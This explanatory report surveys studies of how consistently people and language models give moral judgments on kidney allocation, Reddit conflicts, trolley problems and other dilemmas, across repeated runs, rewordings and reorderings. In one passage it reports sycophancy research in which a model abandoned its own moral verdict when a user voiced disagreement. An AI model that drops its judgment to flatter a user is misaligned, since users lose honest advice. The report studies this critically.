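The researchers also trained AI systems to predict individual participants' choices. For the least stable participants, predictions usually got worse the further ahead they reached, which steady noise wouldn't explain either. People's rules probably drift a little over several days, but noise could account for most of the disagreement between sessions.

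### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues suspected that people were changing in different ways, so they divided participants by how stable their answers were and how stable their rules were:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Decision rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
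| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also relied more on the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and kept changing how much each one mattered |

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, so about half had to count as unstable however consistent the whole sample was. The group sizes therefore don't mean that half of all people are unstable. The groups also overlap for a statistical reason, since erratic answers make the rule reconstructed from them look erratic too.

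Participants whose answers and rules were both unstable answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable rules. Some of the faster group may have been rushing, which complicates the finding about haste.

Some of the apparent instability in people's rules can also come from describing those rules with fixed weights. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, point out that many people use shortcuts that such weights can't represent. Some consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. Others count the features that favor each patient and choose the patient with more. Suppose a participant who uses the first shortcut sees mostly patients with no dependents or one dependent in one session, and patients with two or three in the next. The estimated weight on dependents will fall, although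 the participant's rule hasn't changed.

### Legitimate change or noise?

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system built to follow people's preferences should respect legitimate changes in their moral preferences and ignore arbitrary ones. A change is *legitimate* if, for example, someone's judgment has developed through experience and reflection, and *arbitrary* if it is due to tiredness or wandering attention. Legitimate change in this sense is somewhat broader than reasoned change, because a person can work out what matters to them through practice without being able to name a new argument.

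Both kinds of change can look the same in the data. Participants with stable answers came to rely more heavily on their most important feature. They may have been getting tired and saving effort, in which case the system should follow their earlier choices, made while they were still considering everything. Or they may have started out unsure and gradually discovered what they cared about, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

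For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, using two of the contested pairs from the earlier study. While explaining their reasoning, four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, then started to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

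Those look like reasoned changes, and they happened within a single conversation, so at least some people have moral views on this subject that a few minutes of thought can change. Survey participants may have changed their answers for different reasons, because the interviewers prompted people to explain themselves and the surveys mostly didn't.

The interviews also show what a close case feels like. One interviewee called a version of Contested 2 "really difficult" and chose the patient who would gain more years of life. Another thought the pros and cons canceled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. Either of them could plausibly have used the other's criterion if asked again a week later.

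Changing an answer might not be a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues note that a participant who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time while their underlying values stay the same, and participants had to pick one in the survey. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies indecision with similar kidney questions, whereas earlier work had concentrated on strict preferences. Indifference can't explain everything, though, because participants who were indifferent on every contested pair would have averaged about 59% over 20 answers, far below the 86% to 88% that Boerstler and colleagues found. Most people evidently leaned one way, even if they didn't always choose that way.

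Asking people to choose repeatedly may also change what they prefer. According to research that *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews, making a choice can alter a person's preferences, mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Someone who hesitates between two patients in the first session might grow attached to whichever one they happened to pick. That would make their later answers more consistent without making them better.

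One proposed remedy is to question people about their contradictions as they arise. *From Recommendation to Reflection* (Samkari and Eskridge, 2026) describes a decision-support system that would do this in a simulated wildfire. The system would present a choice again in morally stronger terms. If the person's new answer contradicted the earlier one, the system would help clarify whether the change reflected the particular situation or a real change in values. The paper offers hypotheses about the system but has not yet tested them.

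### How far the results generalize

Many participants dropped out. Of the 82 people Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their second study, only 29 answered all 600 questions, and the analysis included the 52 who answered at least half. Of the 1,410 people in the larger study, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. People who return for repeated 20-minute surveys about kidney patients are probably more conscientious than those who quit, so the wider public may be less consistent than the participants who stayed. But boredom could have lowered those participants' consistency, because someone on their five-hundredth pair may answer less carefully than someone who decides only once.

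Boerstler and colleagues' participants came mainly from the United States. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares AI models with human data on kidney dilemmas. It warns that the human data come mainly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and that attitudes to indecision may differ elsewhere.

None of the studies sampled transplant doctors or kidney patients as a group. Experience might make people more consistent, but there is little evidence either way. The closest comparison comes from *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions*, a study of how people value states of health. On two occasions, patients and members of the public chose between being dead and being in the worst health state on a questionnaire. The patients gave the same answer 82.3% of the time and the public 83.6%. Having been ill apparently didn't make people more consistent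 on that question, but the question wasn't about who should receive treatment, and patients don't have a transplant doctor's training.

These answers also had no effect on who received a kidney. Real stakes might make people think harder, although the response times give no reason to expect that a few more seconds would help. A bigger difference may be that real decision-makers, such as a hospital committee, can ask for missing facts. Several interviewees said they needed more information about the patients, and Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues point out that a person who has to fill such gaps with assumptions may assume something different next time.

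## How often do language models contradict themselves on moral questions?

Language models usually repeat their verdict when asked an identical moral question several times. The four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave three matching verdicts on 87% to 96% of everyday conflicts. They changed their verdicts far more often when the researchers reworded the conflict or rearranged the instructions.

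The conflicts came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025. For each post, a model had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is at fault, everyone is at fault, no one is at fault, or the post leaves out something important. The researchers set the temperature to 0.4 throughout.

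| Model | Three identical runs did not all agree | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of viewpoint | Flips when the explanation comes first | Flips when the instructions move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
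| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

GPT-4.1 failed to give three matching verdicts on about 115 posts, and DeepSeek V3 on about 394. Both would probably have been less consistent at a temperature of 1. The models gave their verdict before explaining it, so a few randomly sampled tokens determined each verdict. A model choosing between two verdicts that gives one of them in 89% of runs at a temperature of 0.4 would give it in only about 70% at 1.

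Some of these disagreements are minor, such as a change from "no one at fault" to "other party at fault", since both verdicts clear the narrator. The researchers classified 78 changes of verdict from repeated runs on unedited posts, and only 45% were switches between blaming and clearing the narrator. Counting only those reversals would roughly halve the rates in the first column.

The choice of model mattered more than the luck of a single run. On average, two different models agreed on only 71% of posts.

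### How widely a model's verdicts spread

Three runs give a crude picture of any one post. A model that would give the same verdict 14 times out of 15 and a model that is evenly split can both return two matching verdicts and one odd one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ran 200 of the posts 15 times each and summarized the results with *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when every verdict is the same and 1 when all five verdicts are equally common:

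normalized entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + ... + *p*₅ log *p*₅) / log 5

Each *p* is the share of runs that gave one of the five verdicts, and a verdict that never appears adds nothing. Suppose a model blames the other party in 12 of 15 runs and blames no one in the remaining three. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives 0.31. The result is 0.15 when one run in 15 differs from the rest, and 0.43 when the runs split 8–7 between two verdicts.

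The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Very different patterns can produce similar averages. A model would get about the same figure as DeepSeek if it gave one stray verdict on every post, or if it was unanimous on half the posts and split 12–3 on the rest.

Editing a post was more likely to flip the verdict if the post had higher entropy, which matches the close-case pattern from the kidney studies. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the method behind the lower figures is clear. The researchers calculated entropy from 14 of the runs and counted flips against the remaining one, so that one odd verdict couldn't raise both numbers. GPT-4.1's correlation may be low partly because its entropy was close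 to zero on most posts, leaving little variation to correlate with flips.

### Retelling the same conflict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much the way a story is told matters by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all 100 kept the central conflict.

The mildest rewrites, surface edits such as removing a background sentence or adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this as no more than the models' ordinary run-to-run variability, since the three identical runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable. An odd verdict in any of the three runs counted toward the 8.3%, whereas the 7.5% came from comparing a single verdict on each edited post with the most common verdict from the three original runs.

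A fairer baseline is how often a fourth run on the unedited post would depart from the majority of the first three. If a model gives one verdict with probability *p* and another the rest of the time, then:

chance that a fourth run departs from the majority = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)]

The share of verdicts expected to flip from rerunning alone is always between one third and two thirds of 3*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that three runs do not all agree. An 8.3% disagreement rate therefore means that rerunning alone would flip roughly 3% to 6% of verdicts, a little below the 7.5% that flipped after surface edits. For GPT-4.1, the expected rate is under 3%, but the observed rate was 7.3%. Only DeepSeek V3 varied enough between reruns to explain all of its flips. Irrelevant details apparently change some verdicts, though not many.

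Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. A first-person version without any reference to Reddit flipped 21.3%, although the original posts were already in the first person. That version mostly changed the forum's language. "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", and the verdict labels changed to match. Someone can be at fault for a quarrel without being an asshole, so the models may have been answering a slightly different question. The 24.3% average for the two versions therefore probably overstates the effect of viewpoint alone.

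The remaining rewrites, which added or changed a sentence that might sway a reader, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said no one was at fault, but three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that flips like these could be reasonable, since a narrator's attitude might be evidence of how he behaved.

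"No one at fault" was the most fragile verdict. The paper gives its flip rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. The second set of figures also gives rates of 50.6% for "everyone", 29.8% for "narrator" and 8.9% for "other party", but it can't be an average over all the rewrites. "Other party" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so those rates would mean that at least about 18% of all verdicts flipped, and the paper reports 12.4%. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, and it makes sense because verdicts that blame everyone or no one often reflect arguments for both sides.

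### Rearranging the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts flipped. When they moved the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model, 22.5% flipped.

A model's consistency across identical runs was a poor guide to its consistency when the prompt changed. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models across identical runs, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. Each percentage is based on only 100 posts, so small differences between models mean little, but this gap is too wide to be chance.

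The researchers conclude that the form of the instructions matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison is imperfect because they chose those 100 posts to include equal numbers of four verdicts, which gave fragile verdicts a much larger share than in the full set. A typical batch of forum posts would probably have produced fewer flips.

When the models received a post with no instructions, their free-form advice seemed to imply a different verdict 55% of the time. That figure depends on GPT-4.1-mini, a second model that sorted the advice into the five verdicts. On a validation sample, it matched the two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters matched each other 68% of the time. It was much better at judging whether the advice blamed the narrator at all. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% without instructions, so models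 do seem gentler when nobody asks them to judge.

### Does longer reasoning make models steadier?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts when the position of the instructions changed, although thinking a conflict through should, in principle, make a model less sensitive to where the instructions are placed.

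The best evidence on how reasoning affects consistency comes from pairs that differ only in whether the model reasons first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions on 69.2% of items with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek did so on 61.3% with reasoning and 58.6% without. OpenAI's o3-mini was consistent on 78.4% of items, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

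Models were less consistent on posts where they double-checked their reasoning. When the reasoning included a check under all three sets of instructions, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Hard posts seem to prompt more checking, much as hard kidney choices made people slower, so the checking itself probably doesn't cause the inconsistency.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports a more favorable result on the trolley problem, where reasoning made the models' answers more uniform across 100 runs of each prompt, mainly because fewer runs ended in refusal or indecision. On the footbridge dilemma, reasoning models endorsed pushing the man in 43% to 71% of responses to prompts that described the scenario, while models without reasoning almost never did. Reasoning may make a model's answers more consistent when it already leans strongly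 one way, but less consistent when it would otherwise reject an option outright.

### Ratings and free text

Models look less consistent when they answer on a finer scale. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on healthcare cases. In these cases, a patient lost out on a scarce treatment because of a habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. Seven models ran both with and without reasoning, making 19 configurations. Each configuration rated how responsible the patient was ten times per condition, at a temperature of 1.

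In the median configuration, between 63% and 84% of ratings matched that configuration's most common rating, depending on the question. The models were most consistent on whether a patient was responsible for the habit itself (84% on a five-point scale) and less consistent on whether the patient was responsible for missing out on treatment (68%). The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 20%, but with only ten runs, an average of about 38% of random ratings would match the most common one.

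Even a score of 63% doesn't mean models often changed sides, since moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a departure. The ten runs were also not exact repeats, because each model could see its earlier answers from the same session. One different rating early on could therefore affect later ones.

The same models were much more consistent when deciding who should get the treatment. They could choose either patient or leave it to chance, and most configurations left it to chance nearly every time. Their answers were therefore predictable, but perhaps not very useful to a hospital committee looking for a reason to prefer one patient.

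Free text is harder still to score. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *SaGE*. They had a model paraphrase each of 10,000 moral questions five times, and collected answers from 11 models. They also turned each answer into a "rule of thumb", a short statement of the principle behind it. Their score rises as the answers, or the rules, become more similar in meaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score for answers, 0.681, and GPT-4 scored 0.641.

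Those numbers can't be converted into a rate of contradiction. Two answers can share most of their content and reach opposite conclusions, or reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The score also correlated only moderately (0.56) with human judgments of whether answers meant the same thing.

Bonagiri and colleagues also measured consistency at different temperatures, both when a question was repeated and when it was paraphrased. Raising the temperature made answers to the identical question less consistent but hardly affected consistency across paraphrases. Lowering the temperature may therefore remove most of the variation that a retest would detect without making the model less sensitive to wording.

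Telling GPT-3.5 which rule of thumb to follow raised its score from 0.438 to 0.548. But when *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked several models to reason from a single ethical theory, it still found significant inconsistency across nearly identical scenarios.

### Newer models

The four models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main study date from 2024 and 2025. Some later models look more consistent, at least on easier questions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave 11 models 240 short moral stories and had each model judge each story "wrong" or "acceptable" 21 times. They report how often all 21 verdicts matched for the three models that a user's opinion swayed most: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. These models gave the same verdict every time on 175 to 223 of the stories, or 73% to 93%.

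That is a demanding test, because a model that gives its usual verdict 97% of the time would be unanimous on 91% of stories over three runs but on only 53% over 21. Many of the stories, however, are as lopsided as the easiest kidney pairs. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times. Even so many matching answers don't seem to show that a model will stand by its verdict, since Sonnet 5 switched to "wrong" when a user expressed fairly confident disagreement. Across all the stories on which it had been unanimous, the same kind of remark raised its rate of switching by 17.5 percentage points.

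Repeating a question also can't reveal a bias that affects every run. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models on 20 established moral dilemmas at a temperature of 1. With reasoning turned off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. A model with this bias could answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself from one question to the other.

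If researchers retest a model after days or weeks, as they do with people, the delay itself shouldn't affect a model that keeps no record of earlier requests. But a company can change the system behind a model's name in the meantime, and Huang documents a change in behavior under an unchanged name. To tell such a change from ordinary sampling variation, researchers would also need to repeat the questions on the same day.

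No study appears to have published repeated moral verdicts from GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Studies of models almost as new often take only one answer to each prompt, so they can't show how much answers vary between runs. For example, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) took one answer to each prompt when it surveyed Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in October 2026 about people's motives.

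## Do wording and order move models more than they move people?

The wording of a yes-or-no question affects models more than people, at least in the main experiments that gave both the same dilemmas. Context, such as whether the victim is a relative, changes models' and people's judgments by similar amounts, though not in the same cases. People's judgments also depend on which case they heard first, but order can't affect a model that receives each case in a separate request.

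A retest with identical wording misses effects like these, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts showed.

### Order and wording effects in people

Even professional philosophers judge the trolley problem differently depending on what they have just read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). One was to flip a switch that sent the boxcar toward a single person. The other was to put someone in its path, either by pushing them or by dropping them through a trapdoor.

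The switch case averaged 3.2 when participants saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, crossing the midpoint from good to bad. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who have just condemned a push may feel obliged to treat the switch the same way. The share of participants who gave both cases the same rating rose from 24% when the switch came first to 45% when it came second.

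Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem were no less susceptible. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but their order effects were no smaller.

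An earlier experiment by the same researchers, from 2012, found similar order effects in philosophers' judgments of cases. It also found that order affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. With the cases in one order, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% in the other. The later study did not replicate this result (the figures were 59% and 62%), so the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their judgments of cases.

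Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a nuclear meltdown will kill 600 people unless someone intervenes. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Across this problem and a similar one about a disease, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

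Those percentages come from different people, so they don't give a flip rate directly, but they do set a minimum:

79% − 32% = share who would gamble only under "die" − share who would gamble only under "saved"

At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording. The share could be as high as 89%, if 68% would have switched in the expected direction and 21% in the other. Most framing effects on moral judgments are much smaller than this one.

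Some of these people may have had a reason to answer the two versions differently. If they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the gamble would be more attractive in the second version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because experts should know that the numbers are exact. The preference also weakened when the problem came second, even though the wording was the same.

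Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups can't show how widespread framing effects are. They tested four types of framing effect within the same people and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But people also reverse about 14% of their ratings on sacrificial dilemmas when nothing relevant has changed. If they reversed 20% after a rewording, the new wording might explain only a small part of those reversals.

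People can sometimes correct these inconsistencies. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people judged morally equivalent cases more consistently when they had a chance to judge them again.

### The same dilemmas for people and models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports the most direct comparison between models and people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four experiments. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The second varied the phrasing and had 474 new participants. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied.

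The researchers looked for two biases that are easy to confuse. The first is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. Suppose your roommate needs help while you're on an important call. Someone could ask whether you would leave the call to help, or whether you would stay on it instead of helping. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, because both questions offer the same choice. The second bias, called *omission bias*, is a preference for whichever option means not acting. It favors staying on the call in this example, but if the call hadn't started and you were already sitting with your roommate, it would favor staying to help.

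Switching between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question changed people's answers less than the models'. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in the Reddit experiment, the average difference between versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models, roughly two to seven times as large. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, found a tendency to answer "no" in every model except GPT-4o in the second experiment.

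An average gap measures bias, though, and people can be inconsistent without being biased. If 10% of participants switched toward an option after a rewording and another 10% switched away from it, the average gap would be zero. The 4.6-point figure shows that yes-no wording doesn't push people strongly in one direction, but individuals may still give incompatible answers to the two versions.

The models' omission bias was also stronger than people's. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. This difference is harder to call an error. Many moral philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who holds that view can reasonably give different answers when the default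 changes, but the view doesn't justify giving different answers to "yes" and "no" versions of the same choice.

Dolan also describes a fourth experiment, which traced both biases to chatbot training. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore don't seem inevitable in language models.

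Some newer and larger models do better. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models two versions of each of 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a friend can end an injured deer's suffering by killing it. The first version asks whether the model would have the friend kill the deer, and the second says the friend is about to do it and asks whether the model would stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

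The share of such double "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The larger model had the lower rate in both the Gemma 3 family (30% for 27B, 55% for 12B) and the Llama 3.1 family (11% for 70B, 49% for 8B). Gemini's low rate overstates its consistency, because the model also answered "yes" to both versions of 23% of scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent overall, favoring the same outcome in 84% of scenarios.

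Those figures probably exaggerate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting advice when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models' omission bias averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones. No people were tested, so the results can't show whether the best models have reached the human level.

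### How much of a flip is moral?

A model may change its answer when a question is rephrased without changing its judgment of the case. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the affirmative verdict is expressed by the word "yes", which is also listed first. If the answer changes when "approve" becomes "oppose", the verdict, the word or its position could be responsible. Huang's 2026 study of yes-no bias separates these three factors.

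Huang first measured how much less often a model favored a course of action when "yes" was the answer supporting it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, the difference was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, when "yes" came first. Printing "no" first left the meaning of the words unchanged but swapped their positions. The difference fell to −0.49, which allows a simple calculation:

effect of the word = (−0.91 + −0.49) / 2 = −0.70

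effect of the position = (−0.91 − −0.49) / 2 = −0.21

Neither number reflects anything about the dilemmas. To check whether the model was avoiding the affirmative verdict or just the word "yes", Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varied what each stood for. The remaining bias toward either verdict was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the apparent change in the model's verdicts came from a bias against the word "yes" and against one position on the page. Some of the model's responses were unusable, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

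OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, its answers barely changed when the yes-or-no question was reversed (−0.08), so it would have passed a conventional test. But with neutral labels, it leaned toward affirming whichever statement it was asked about (0.42). In the yes-or-no version, a bias against the word "yes" had presumably canceled this out. More reasoning reduced Luna's lean to 0.22, while reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's yes-no difference.

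Both kinds of bias were largest when a model was nearly indifferent between the two courses of action. When it clearly favored one, the paired answers agreed. As in the kidney studies, answers were least consistent in close cases, but the models' answers shifted in a predictable direction instead of varying at random.

Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words instead of choosing from options. Two other models then classified more than 23,000 responses. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them, and they never classified the same response as supporting opposite sides. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of the two courses, with a median of 0.87 across the dilemmas. Most models therefore seem to have a fairly stable leaning, even though their yes-or-no answers are erratic. A correlation that high still allows reversals on close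 cases, and Huang did not test whether rewording the dilemmas themselves would change the decisions.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that the labels on the options could distort conclusions about what models value. They repeated an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the models' preferences, often reversing them.

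The original experiment had also distributed its options unevenly. If one kind of victim appears more often under "Case 1", a model that favors "Case 1" will seem to have a moral preference about victims. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models' preferences disappeared on several dimensions, and their choices looked random. When the right answer was clear, the models stayed accurate despite changes to the prompt. People did not take this relabeling test. However, other survey research that Oh and Demberg review found that typos and scrambled letters significantly changed models' answers, while people are known to be little affected by such changes.

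Some flips aren't even between two moral answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that GPT-4o advised pulling the trolley lever in 41.5% of responses and the reasoning model o1-mini in 99.2%. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* repeated the test in March 2026 with four ways of asking. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

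| Way of asking | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: names the problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Lists "no" before "yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Describes the scenario in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Asks whether pulling is "morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4o's increase from 14% to 100% was mostly a shift from not taking a side to taking one, rather than a moral reversal. With the original prompt, 69% of its responses refused to answer or avoided taking a side, and only 17% said "no".

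In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o-mini almost never said the user should push the man, but it called pushing him permissible 92% of the time. Those answers don't strictly conflict, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. Its high "yes" rates on the trolley problem are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because it also answered "yes" to a version that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

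The same study included an accidental retest of GPT-4o, which said "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time on March 14, with the same model version and settings. Its answers were stable within each session, so sampling doesn't explain the drop, but a change to OpenAI's safety filters might.

### When the verdict should change

Some changes in a story are relevant to the moral judgment. A law-abiding person might refuse to smuggle medicine for a stranger but do it for their own child, and many people would think no worse of them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested three changes of this kind. One spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

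The researchers tested 22 models. They asked about each scenario 60 times, with different phrasings and both orders of the options, so that the effects of wording and order would average out. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw only one version of any scenario.

Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule when the context changed. People's shifts were in the same range, at 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 after vivid descriptions and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. Most models showed the opposite pattern, responding most to explicit benefits. People and models therefore look similarly sensitive to context overall, but people give more weight to relationships.

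Models that agreed with people on the basic scenarios didn't always shift their judgments as people did in response to context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority's leaning on half of the basic scenarios. The correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.40 for explicit benefits and 0.09 for relationships. Each correlation is based on at most 20 scenarios, so values below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance and are weak evidence about any one model.

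Sauter and Schirmer call all three kinds of context morally relevant, which is a moral position. A strict utilitarian would say that a stranger's life matters as much as a relative's, so changing the verdict for a relative is favoritism. Someone who thinks families have special duties to one another would say the verdict should change. Vivid screams are perhaps the weakest reason to change a verdict, unless they make a reader notice suffering that was already part of the story. A hospital committee would need to decide which of these changes in context should matter before it could score a model's responses to them.

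In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested much less relevant context by placing short stories about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories reduced one small model's probability of following a moral rule by more than 30% on average, even in cases with a clear answer. Neutral and pleasant stories also reduced this probability, so much of the drop came from adding any story at all. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was mostly unaffected.

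Such distractions may affect people too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment in which a clean smell influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, though in the opposite direction. Since Shaw and colleagues did not test people, their results can't show whether models or people are easier to distract.

### Two meanings of order

Order effects are especially hard to compare because researchers usually test different kinds in people and models. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the first case influenced how participants judged the second. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes this pattern as widespread in moral dilemmas. A model that judges each case in a separate request has no earlier case to influence it, so it has an advantage over people on this measure. It could lose that advantage if it judged the cases in one conversation.

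Studies of models more often reverse two options within a single question. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations fell into seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. The researchers wanted to know whether each model's choices were *transitive*. A model that judges harm worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, should also judge harm worse than disloyalty. Otherwise, no ranking can describe its choices.

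Wasson and colleagues found that only 36 of 60 sets of models' choices passed the most lenient test of transitivity. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the failures of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with no change in three of its six comparisons. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the researchers turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the models' first answer tokens directly.

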